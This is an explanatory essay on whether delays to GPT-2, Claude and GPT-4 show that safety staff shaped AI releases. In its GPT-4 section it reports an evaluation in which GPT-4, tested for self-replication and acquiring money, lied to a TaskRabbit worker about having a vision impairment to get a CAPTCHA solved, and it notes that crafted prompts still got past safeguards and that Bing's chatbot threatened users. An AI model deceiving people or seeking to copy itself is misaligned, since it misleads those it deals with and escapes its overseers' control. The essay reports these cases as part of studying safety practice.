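# Delayed AI releases as evidence of safety staff's influence: GPT-2, Claude, GPT-4 and Voice Engine

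## What a delay can prove, and the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

AI companies employ safety staff to find or reduce the risks of their models. These staff include alignment researchers, who study how to make a model behave as its makers intend; policy staff, who study its effects on society; red-teamers, who try to make a model do harm so that its faults are found before release; and members of internal review boards. People disagree about how much influence safety staff have over what their employers release. Those who think they have some often point to four delays. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude in 2022. OpenAI waited six to eight months between training GPT-4 and releasing it in March 2023, and in 2024 it withheld Voice Engine, a system that imitates a person's voice.

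Safety staff can warn about a release, but management usually decides whether it goes ahead. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane writes that corporate laboratories review papers before publication and can block them, though they may seldom do so. This power can also work against people who warn of risks. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked its researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the dangers of large language models, and she left the company in the dispute.

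A late release therefore shows little by itself. The engineers may not have finished the model, computers to run it may be scarce, or the lawyers may be nervous, and a company that waited for any of these reasons has a motive to call the delay caution afterwards. Saying that safety staff caused a delay means claiming that the company would have released the model sooner if they had not intervened. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, but four questions help to narrow it down.

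1. Was a product ready that the company would otherwise have released?
2. Who raised the concern, and who had the authority to decide?
3. What other causes were at work?
4. Does the evidence date from the time, or from a later account by the company?

### The model and its four releases

GPT-2 is a program that continues a piece of text. OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no commercial product, announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

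GPT-2 could continue a sentence or two of text for a page and mostly stay on the subject. In the best-known sample, the researchers supplied an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued it as a news report, with an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water. By OpenAI's count, about half of its attempts on familiar subjects like Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical ones.

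At the time, AI researchers customarily put a model's weights online along with the paper. For GPT-2, OpenAI published the paper, some of the code and only the smallest of four models, with 124 million parameters. It said it withheld the larger versions because people could use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It wrote that other researchers could reproduce the work, but that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to talk.

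In February, OpenAI announced no schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, when it published a model with 355 million parameters. The term means releasing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones later, watching for misuse in between. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, notes that the research these pauses are meant to allow takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

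OpenAI released the third model, with 774 million parameters, on 20 August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it planned to release the last model within a few months unless its research partners or actual misuse gave it reason to stop. It released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November.

With the last step OpenAI published what it had learned:

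- **Credibility.** Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the model's text for credibility out of ten. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small size of the last increase as a reason to go ahead.
- **Misuse.** It had seen no strong evidence of any. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown, however, that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for their own ideology.
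- **Detection.** OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

The credibility scores and the absence of misuse supported release, but the detection result did not. OpenAI also acknowledged that other groups had released larger models since August. It wrote that it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

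### Who wanted to hold it back

The inside account comes from Shevlane's interviews with two members of OpenAI's policy team, given the pseudonyms Cameron and Robin. Cameron, a senior figure, said that almost all release decisions at the company, including the one on GPT-2, began with many employees trying out the new system. During 2018 employees passed samples around, and many people were worried. He remembered colleagues telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around December or January he sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results on the company's chat system, after which colleagues grew more alarmed.

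The midterm warning, though vivid, may not have delayed anything. The model was still improving with training, and neither Cameron nor Shevlane mentions a release planned for that autumn.

Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron called the decision partly symbolic, arguing that progress would speed up and that researchers would not be ready when the stakes were high unless they began to change their publishing habits while the stakes were low. Robin also spoke of symbolism. The wish to change publishing habits predated the alarm about the samples. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that OpenAI staff helped write, asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings, and OpenAI's charter of the same year predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The policy team had been looking for a case to try this on.

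In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that others were about to talk about machine-written text, and that OpenAI should frame the subject first. This explains some of the announcement's timing and tone, but much less of the decision to withhold the full model, since OpenAI could have framed the subject just as well by publishing everything.

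The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the *Malicious Use* report's lead author now worked at OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision. This was Miles Brundage, a research scientist on the policy team. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* lists his help in devising the release strategy among his most significant work. Shevlane also gives the policy team a leading role. Its members did much of the work behind the later stages. In April 2019, one of them alarmed Cameron by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to decide well.

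The February announcement carries seven names. Brundage and Jack Clark, the head of the policy team, were policy staff. Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu had built the model, and Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever led research at the company. Daniela Amodei also signed, and two years later she founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, Clark and others. The acknowledgments for comments on drafts include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Tasha McCauley, a board member. So the company's leaders knew of the decision, and some of them signed the announcement explaining it. Neither OpenAI's posts nor Shevlane's interviews identify who gave final approval.

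Shevlane also mentions nobody inside OpenAI who argued for publishing the full model at once. This makes the policy team's influence harder to measure. Overcoming opposition would have shown that the team changed the outcome, but its colleagues may already have been willing to delay.

### The charge of publicity, and the other objections

Many academic researchers disliked the decision, and their most common charge was that OpenAI was using it as advertising. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists could see the work. In 2019 it was also moving away from its non-profit form and raising capital, and a model described as too dangerous to publish attracts press coverage. If the charge is right, concern about misuse was a pretext, and the influence of safety staff explains very little of the decision.

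The suspicion that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 for publicity has some basis. By Cameron's account, the policy team did want attention before Google got any. But the attention was for a new publishing norm, which some of them had discussed in print a year before GPT-2 existed. Cameron said they also expected a hostile reception, and they got one. Shevlane adds that the suspicion would have arisen whatever the motive, because a laboratory that calls its work dangerously new is also claiming credit for a breakthrough, and researchers are quick to resent such claims.

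Critics replied that there was no breakthrough. One mocked the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous because it had slightly improved on the record for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the record had fallen from 18.3 to 17.48. The methods were indeed familiar, and GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of OpenAI's previous model. Howard, who had helped develop some of those methods, thought the critics were missing the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed and because the hard part in the history of technology has usually been showing that something can be done at all.

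A more practical objection was that others could soon replicate the model. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. The model's predecessor had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. The new model was about ten times larger, so Howard estimated that training it in a month would take about eighty processors, which would cost around $50,000 to rent, or perhaps $100,000 with the inevitable mistakes. He concluded that withholding the model would give the world at least a couple of months to prepare, much as computer-security researchers warn of a flaw before they publish the details. But he also concluded that the people most likely to abuse the model, such as a foreign government trying to disrupt an election, could easily pay $100,000, while the small organisations that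 might build defences could not. Howard ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Rowan Zellers, who built a rival system called Grover, told Shevlane that the biggest danger lay in not releasing the model, because researchers could not then learn to counter it. OpenAI shared the larger models with a few outside groups and named four university partners in August, but Zellers said it had offered his team only a restricted demonstration, without the weights. Robin answered that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to bring down a government, so OpenAI was consulting disinformation experts about that. Another of Shevlane's interviewees doubted that releasing the model would help people defend against it, remarking that early access to nuclear technology would not have given everyone a defence against nuclear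 weapons.

Some people outside OpenAI defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that it was justified because fake media was easier to make than ever and people relied more heavily than ever on social media for the truth.

### What the delay achieved

The argument about replication had an answer within months, because several groups tried. Shevlane followed them one by one.

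Grover came first, in late May 2019, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It was a model similar to GPT-2, built specifically to write fake news. The project also produced a detector for such text and took less than two months. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. Zellers and his colleagues held back the largest version, partly out of respect for researchers who shared OpenAI's worries, but they sent it to any researcher who asked by email. They did little more to check who was asking than search the web for the person's name.

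In June an undergraduate in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using roughly $43,000 worth of computing time that Google gave him free because it wanted researchers to train such models on its chips. Leahy wrote to OpenAI, and within a day Clark was on a call with him, explaining how propagandists might use the model. Leahy found this informative but still meant to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that a laboratory should be able to take its time over a release without others forcing it to hurry, because one day the model might be dangerous. Leahy did not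 publish his version, which later proved to be much weaker than the original.

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, put a 1.5-billion-parameter model online that was nearly as good as OpenAI's. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing, most of it wasted on variants no better than their first attempt. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September a team at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer.

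Some companies, however, limited what they released. Hugging Face and AI21 both trained models of this type and declined to release larger ones than OpenAI had, although AI21 thought the danger of fake news was overstated. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but withheld the weights, according to Cameron to avoid bad publicity.

Shevlane estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model comparable to the full GPT-2. The release dates of similar models support this. Someone willing to pose as an academic could perhaps have obtained the largest Grover model a little under four months after the February announcement. Anyone could download the Brown students' model after six months, and CTRL after seven.

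That figure differs from OpenAI's own delay, which lasted nearly nine months. For the last two or three of those months, the company was withholding something people could get elsewhere. Withholding the model also prompted some of the replication that made the delay ineffective. Zellers's group and the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own versions because they couldn't get access to it. Leahy was drawn to replicating it partly because OpenAI had made it sound forbidden.

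### Would OpenAI have released it sooner?

If nobody at OpenAI had worried about misuse or publishing norms, the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 would very probably have come out in February 2019 or soon after. The model already existed in February, and OpenAI had nothing to sell, so it had no product launch to prepare. Other labs would have put the weights online with the paper. OpenAI's charter had made that a little less automatic, but it did so for safety reasons too.

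It is less certain how much of this to credit to safety staff in particular. They wrote the case for withholding before the model existed, led the release, and ran the stages that followed. OpenAI had no written thresholds for release at the time, so the decision depended heavily on the judgement of the people involved. But the people who built the model and those who ran research also signed the announcement. The final approver is unknown and no dissent is on record, so the evidence fits equally well with a policy team that persuaded management and with managers who already agreed and left the policy team to work out the details. The delay also lost OpenAI some goodwill among academics but no revenue, so GPT-2 is a poor guide to what a company will do when customers are waiting.

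The other causes mostly affected how the delay was carried out and when it ended. The wish to set a precedent came from the safety staff themselves, so it is hardly a separate explanation from their influence. Competition from Google hurried the announcement. Replication helped end the withholding, though OpenAI's public and private accounts of this differ in emphasis. In November OpenAI wrote that it had stuck to its "original staged release plan" even though larger models were then available. That plan was not quite the original one, since OpenAI had first described it in May. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision.

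The evidence for why OpenAI withheld the model is firmer than the evidence for why it released it, because OpenAI published its reasons for withholding it the day it did so. The evidence for the story of the airport and the midterms is weaker, because it comes from interviews between 2019 and 2021 with members of the team that favoured withholding, who had good reason to remember their worries as serious and their motives as good.

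People who wrote about the decision later were also arguing for their own positions. In a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark, by then at Anthropic, thought that forecast risks do tend to arrive, but that people like him had a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how severely. By that time anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. The following year, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* put much emphasis on learning from the release of real systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He thought the new document leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly argued that when a technology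 improves exponentially, a company that refuses ever to look silly by acting too early will end up acting too late. Whether or not the caution was wise, the announcement of February 2019 is still better evidence of what caused it than anything OpenAI or its former staff have written since.

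## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic, then about a year old, trained its chatbot Claude but did not release it. A few months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and took the lead in the consumer market. Anthropic probably lost a great deal of revenue by withholding Claude, whereas OpenAI had lost none when it withheld GPT-2. Many people who worry about AI risk took Anthropic's decision as a sign that the company was serious about safety.

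### Dates and reasons

The earliest explanation is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March as the company was starting to offer Claude to customers. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic* (2024), a profile for TIME, puts the decision in the summer, when the company had just finished training the chatbot. Both dates may be right, since companies usually keep training a chatbot after they have a first version. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, about three months after the decision if Perrigo's date is right, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay was therefore six or seven months counting from the summer, or nearly a year counting from the spring.

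Accounts of the decision differ more on the reasons than on the dates. Anthropic's 2023 post mentions Claude in a passage about research that makes models more capable. The company published little of that research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and it wrote that it had begun deploying Claude once publicly available models had nearly caught up. That July, the New York Times columnist Roose (2023) wrote in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that Anthropic had held the model back because employees feared people might misuse it. Perrigo, who interviewed Dario Amodei in 2024, writes that Amodei wanted to do more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told him, but "it's not totally clear-cut."

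By February 2026, Amodei was mainly talking about his worry that releasing Claude would have started a race and left too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported these remarks, which he made on an Indian podcast. According to NDTV, he called the choice "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. He estimated that "the world gained a few months".

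Fear of starting a race fits the timing of Claude's release best. That reason for waiting disappeared once somebody else started one, and Anthropic released Claude less than four months after ChatGPT. If Anthropic had been waiting to finish safety tests or add safeguards against misuse, it should have released Claude when that work was done, whatever its competitors were doing. None of these accounts mentions a completed test or a new safeguard that prompted the release. The fear of a race also appears, in guarded terms, in the 2023 post, so Amodei did not invent it three years later.

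### Who decided

Perrigo attributes the decision to Amodei, the chief executive of what was then a company of roughly 50 people. His sister Daniela told Roose that the founders had been "the safety and policy leadership of OpenAI", so employees did not need to persuade management of the risks. The decision is good evidence that leaders with strong views on safety will sometimes delay a valuable product. But because Amodei did not want to release Claude, it is not evidence that employees could have stopped a release he wanted.

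Only Roose credits employees, in half a sentence, and he does not name them or describe what they told Amodei. Roose had spent weeks inside the company, and Perrigo spent three days there and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, but neither reports a memo, a vote or an argument about releasing Claude. People in an office of fifty must have talked about it, and Amodei may have relied heavily on his colleagues' views, but none of these accounts describes their advice. Reviewers also had no published company rule to invoke until September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability without strong enough safeguards.

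The next model, Claude 2, which came out in July 2023, is a better example of safety staff delaying a release at Anthropic. Roose writes that it took months to release, partly because the company's red-teamers kept finding new ways it could be dangerous. He does not give a planned date, so the length of the delay is unknown, and he was observing the company at its invitation. Still, the red-teamers' part in this delay is clearer than anything on record about staff in 2022.

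### The argument from cost

The most careful case for taking the Claude decision seriously is in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Decoding Intentions* asks how outsiders can judge whether a government or company means what it says about AI. It proposes looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that involve a political, reputational or financial loss, so that someone insincere would be less willing to make them. For example, a state shows more resolve in a crisis by mobilising troops than by making a speech, because mobilising is expensive.

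Political scientists had long recognised two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sunk costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI:

| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
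| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the commitment | Continuing checks on AI systems or on the use of chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn them back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the Claude delay under installment costs, because Anthropic kept losing potential revenue for as long as it held the model back and, they thought, could not recover it later. In their view, Anthropic was trying to promote better industry norms, and it showed that it wanted no part in the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had apparently set off at other companies. They thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the model's risks and safeguards, was a less effective signal of commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

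The paper angered Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, where Toner was then a board member. In an email later reported by the New York Times, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work but told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of it better. She later said, as Fortune (2024) reported, that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar account from The New Yorker. The quarrel contributed to the board's decision to dismiss Altman that November, which it reversed within days. Altman reportedly complained about the harm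 to OpenAI, but he does not seem to have disputed what the paper said about Claude.

The argument depends on how large a loss Anthropic expected at the time. In Quek's experiments, installment costs made a signal more believable only when they were high. Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but that estimate was made in hindsight. Even OpenAI did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be. Willison (2023) quotes reporting that some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could bring his company money and fame, but he probably could not have known how much.

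Anthropic also recovered some of the loss through a better reputation, whether or not it intended to in 2022. Roose found that the company's preoccupation with safety had been good for its image and had given its executives more influence with regulators, and Clark told Perrigo that Anthropic was essentially betting that "a safer technology makes more money". However, the company does not seem to have publicised the delay while it lasted, which makes a publicity motive less plausible than it was for GPT-2.

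What Anthropic gave up by not releasing Claude in 2022 is a fairly good reason to believe that its leaders were sincere. But this argument is about the company as a whole, and cannot show who inside it persuaded whom.

### Was Claude ready?

Claude may not have been ready to sell in the summer of 2022. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on GPT-3's engineering at OpenAI, discussed that period in an August 2025 interview. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an automated summary of the interview, says that Claude was then a bot in the workplace chat program Slack, and that Anthropic held it back partly because it was unsure of the effect on society and partly because it had not built the systems to serve the model to many users. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, a page on the same interview, adds that the company hesitated to launch products until ChatGPT's success showed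 the potential. Automated summaries can distort a speaker's words, but an engineering reason is plausible for a company of Anthropic's size. A year later, when it had about 160 employees, its staff still worried that a surge of new users might overwhelm its servers when Claude 2 came out.

The months after ChatGPT's release suggest roughly how long the decision to wait delayed Claude. Anthropic then had strong commercial reasons to hurry, but it still took about three and a half months to release Claude. If it had started the same work at the end of August 2022, Claude would have come out around the middle of December, about three months earlier than it did. By this estimate, the rest of the time between August and Claude's release was needed to turn it into a product. Anthropic could have released something rougher sooner, as OpenAI did when it released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview".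 But Anthropic might not have been first even if it had tried.

### Did OpenAI know?

The decision would have gained the world less time if news of Claude made OpenAI hurry. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, gave a 30% chance that ChatGPT existed largely because someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

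OpenAI's leaders were thinking about rivals. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman emailed the board about releasing a model with roughly the abilities of GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", because he thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. The email, which Willison (2026) published from the exhibits in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, is about a different product and does not mention Anthropic, but it is evidence from the time that Altman was planning a release around what competitors might do.

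If the Atlantic's sources are right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent a race and may have delayed one by only weeks. A secret model can worry a competitor almost as much as a public one. But the hype came from the launch of ChatGPT, which was OpenAI's choice. According to the reporting Willison quotes, some of OpenAI's safety staff did not realise that ChatGPT had come out.

### Did the restraint last?

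In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable model available to the public. Some people in AI safety protested that the company had promised never to release a model better than everyone else's. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's early funders, had understood this to be its policy. The essayist Gwern Branwen had the same impression from a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Branwen remembered it, Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for another company to release a better model before matching it.

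Some Anthropic employees replied that this had been a general aim a few years earlier, but never an explicit commitment. Other defenders said Claude 3 was only about as good as what OpenAI had been selling for a year. Anthropic made no such promise in its 2023 post either, where it wrote of not wishing to speed up progress and of being careful with demonstrations. If Amodei made a promise, he made it in private, and his listeners may have understood him to promise more than he meant.

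The conversation Gwern recalled took place a month before ChatGPT's release, and his account almost exactly matches what Anthropic then did with Claude. If he remembered it correctly, Amodei was applying a general strategy for competing with other laboratories, which makes staff alarm about this particular model a less likely reason for not releasing it.

In early 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says the company now pledges to slow down only if every other leading laboratory verifiably does the same, and calls this a promise that Anthropic will never have to keep. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Anthropic did restrict the release of another model that year, Claude Mythos Preview.

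None of this proves that Amodei was insincere in 2022. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how a state's signal can be honest and still be a poor guide to its future behavior, because its leaders or their aims change. Anthropic had grown from about 50 employees to about 500 by 2024 and had raised more than $7 billion. Its restraint had also depended on competitors from the start. In 2022 it waited until another company released a chatbot, and by 2026 it would slow down only if all its competitors did too.

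### Would Anthropic have released Claude sooner?

Anthropic probably would have released Claude about three months earlier if its leaders had not worried about safety. It had a working chatbot in 2022, though apparently not one it could have offered to the public straight away. Unfinished engineering and doubts about demand also explain a good part of the wait. ChatGPT's success removed both the doubts about demand and the fear of starting a race.

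It is much less clear whether Anthropic would have released Claude sooner without its safety staff. The person with the authority to decide was also the one whose worries are best documented, and he would presumably have had them whatever his red-teamers told him. OpenAI also explained its decision on GPT-2 the day it withheld the model, whereas Anthropic first explained its decision most of a year later, when it had a product to sell and a reputation for caution to build. Anthropic's founders had themselves been safety and policy staff at OpenAI, and by 2022 they could delay a release because they owned the company.

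## The months between training GPT-4 and releasing it

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about three months before it launched ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI said it had spent the months between training and release making the model safer. By then the company had customers, a large partner in Microsoft and competitors close behind, so delaying GPT-4 could cost it far more than delaying GPT-2 had. But the same work also made GPT-4 a product people would pay for, so the influence of safety staff is hard to isolate.

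### Six months or eight

OpenAI has given two figures for how long it worked on GPT-4's safety before launch. The first version of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, states that the company spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. The current version of the *GPT-4 System Card* gives six months in the same sentence, as does OpenAI's product page. The card does not explain the change.

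The wait was between about six and a half and seven and a half months, depending on when in August training ended. OpenAI wrote that it had been working on the model and the release plan since early August, a little over seven months before the release. The eight months it reported are therefore slightly longer than the whole wait. OpenAI may have rounded up or counted the safety tests on unfinished versions of the model that it mentions in a footnote.

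Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that the company spent about six months after GPT-4's initial training making the model both safer and easier to use. Six months of such work is consistent with post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Both figures measure how long people worked, not how long that work delayed the release. If the engineers needed the same six months to finish the product, the safety work may not have delayed the release at all.

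### What OpenAI did with the time

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts as red-teamers, eventually more than 50, from fields such as cybersecurity, biological and nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. They first tested an early version of GPT-4 that followed instructions but had few safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model, then had people test it again, over several rounds.

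Red-teamers found that GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours of research on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons compared with ordinary search engines, but its longer answers were often vague or wrong. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money. One test required a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. The centre concluded that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own.

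OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Contractors wrote model answers and ranked GPT-4's attempts from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-4 to produce answers that this second model would score highly. The contractors' instructions had gaps, and the early GPT-4 answered some dangerous requests and refused some innocent ones. OpenAI therefore added another source of reward, a copy of GPT-4 that used a written rubric to sort answers into types, such as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal, prohibited content or a harmless reply. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering ones known to be safe.

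OpenAI also removed some erotic text from the training data and built classifiers to detect users who broke its rules, so that it could warn or ban them.

The experts' feedback influenced how the released model handled requests about dangerous chemicals. When asked how to make one at home from kitchen supplies, the early version responded with harmful content, while the released version apologised and declined. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the feedback had led it to collect extra training data on requests of this kind. But when testers asked for an antisemitic statement that Twitter would not remove, the released version still wrote one, in more formal language. OpenAI also acknowledged that users could still get around the safeguards with carefully written prompts.

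OpenAI reported that, in its internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content, and 40% more likely to give factual answers. These figures compare two different models, so they combine the effect of the safety work with that of a bigger model trained on more text. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that size and data seemed to explain part of the gain in accuracy.

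The TruthfulQA test, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, separates the two effects better. Before post-training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reports that its work on false statements raised accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. The months of post-training clearly improved the model, though greater truthfulness also makes a model more useful.

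### Work that any company would have done

OpenAI could not have sold GPT-4 to the public straight after its initial training. OpenAI wrote that the model at that stage needed careful prompting even to respond to a question with an answer. A company with no interest in safety would still have trained it to follow instructions and to produce fewer made-up facts.

OpenAI would probably also have taught GPT-4 to refuse some requests, because businesses do not want to put their names on a chatbot that insults people or explains how to launder money. Microsoft learned this in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to one, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on it.

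Who did this work also makes it harder to treat the delay as evidence of safety staff's influence. Lowe and his team were safety staff, since their job was to make models behave as intended, but their methods also turned GPT-4 into a product. Without the team, OpenAI would have had to find other people to do much of the same work, and GPT-4 might even have come out later.

Seven months was also not unusually long for OpenAI. The company says it trained GPT-3.5 about a year before GPT-4's launch, so ChatGPT, which was built on GPT-3.5, came out roughly eight months after that training. People don't generally cite that gap as evidence of caution, though the comparison is rough because developers could use related models sooner.

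Some of the work had little commercial purpose. A purely commercial developer in 2022 would probably not have paid outsiders to check whether its model could replicate itself, or studied how a release would affect international stability. But these projects do not seem to have delayed the launch. The Alignment Research Center never tested the final version of GPT-4, although OpenAI acknowledged that this version had improved in some of the areas that had limited earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that the centre would have to test the final version, and train it specifically for the task, before anyone could judge the risk reliably, but it released the model without waiting for that. Its own staff tested the release version on 10 March, four days before the launch, which left little time to fix anything serious.

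Safety staff most plausibly added time by making the ordinary work more thorough. A commercial developer might have hired ten red-teamers instead of more than 50, run one round of tests instead of several, and accepted more dangerous answers to rare questions. But OpenAI did not publish the dates of the rounds or say which of them the next stage of training had to wait for, so nobody outside the company can work out how much time they added.

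A shortage of computing capacity may also have delayed the release. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" at launch, so it limited how much subscribers could use GPT-4 and put developers on a waiting list. But it released GPT-4 despite the shortage, which suggests that capacity affected the number of users more than the release date. OpenAI also held back GPT-4's ability to read images, which it was preparing with a single partner.

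OpenAI's management was in a hurry during these months. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, wrote a list of complaints about how Altman ran it, dated 30 September 2022. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes her as writing that "in practice our approach is do-everything and do it fast", which she blamed on constant pressure to change priorities. She also wrote that Altman often told her the company was not moving fast enough, and that its most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue. Her complaints were about management rather than safety, and the passages Field quotes do not mention a release date for GPT-4. Still, they make it less likely that OpenAI let the model sit idle. They also suggest a more mundane cause of delay, since moving people between projects usually slows all the projects down.

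### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would make other companies hurry and lower their safety standards, and it gave this as one reason for the months of safety work. To study this risk, it recruited forecasters with good records in prediction competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and sale of GPT-4 would affect how quickly companies raced to develop AI.

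The forecasters predicted that several changes would slow the race, including delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI did not publish how large the forecasters expected these effects to be.

OpenAI almost certainly did not wait the further six months. It does not give the date of the exercise or the release date the forecasters started from. But GPT-4 came out only about seven months after it was trained, so a six-month extension would fit only if OpenAI had originally planned to release the model within weeks of training it. A shorter extension is possible, though OpenAI does not mention one.

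As for publicity, OpenAI wrote that it had learned from recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, that keeping quiet may not help much when a model has new abilities that anyone can try. It gave no comparable reason for rejecting the delay.

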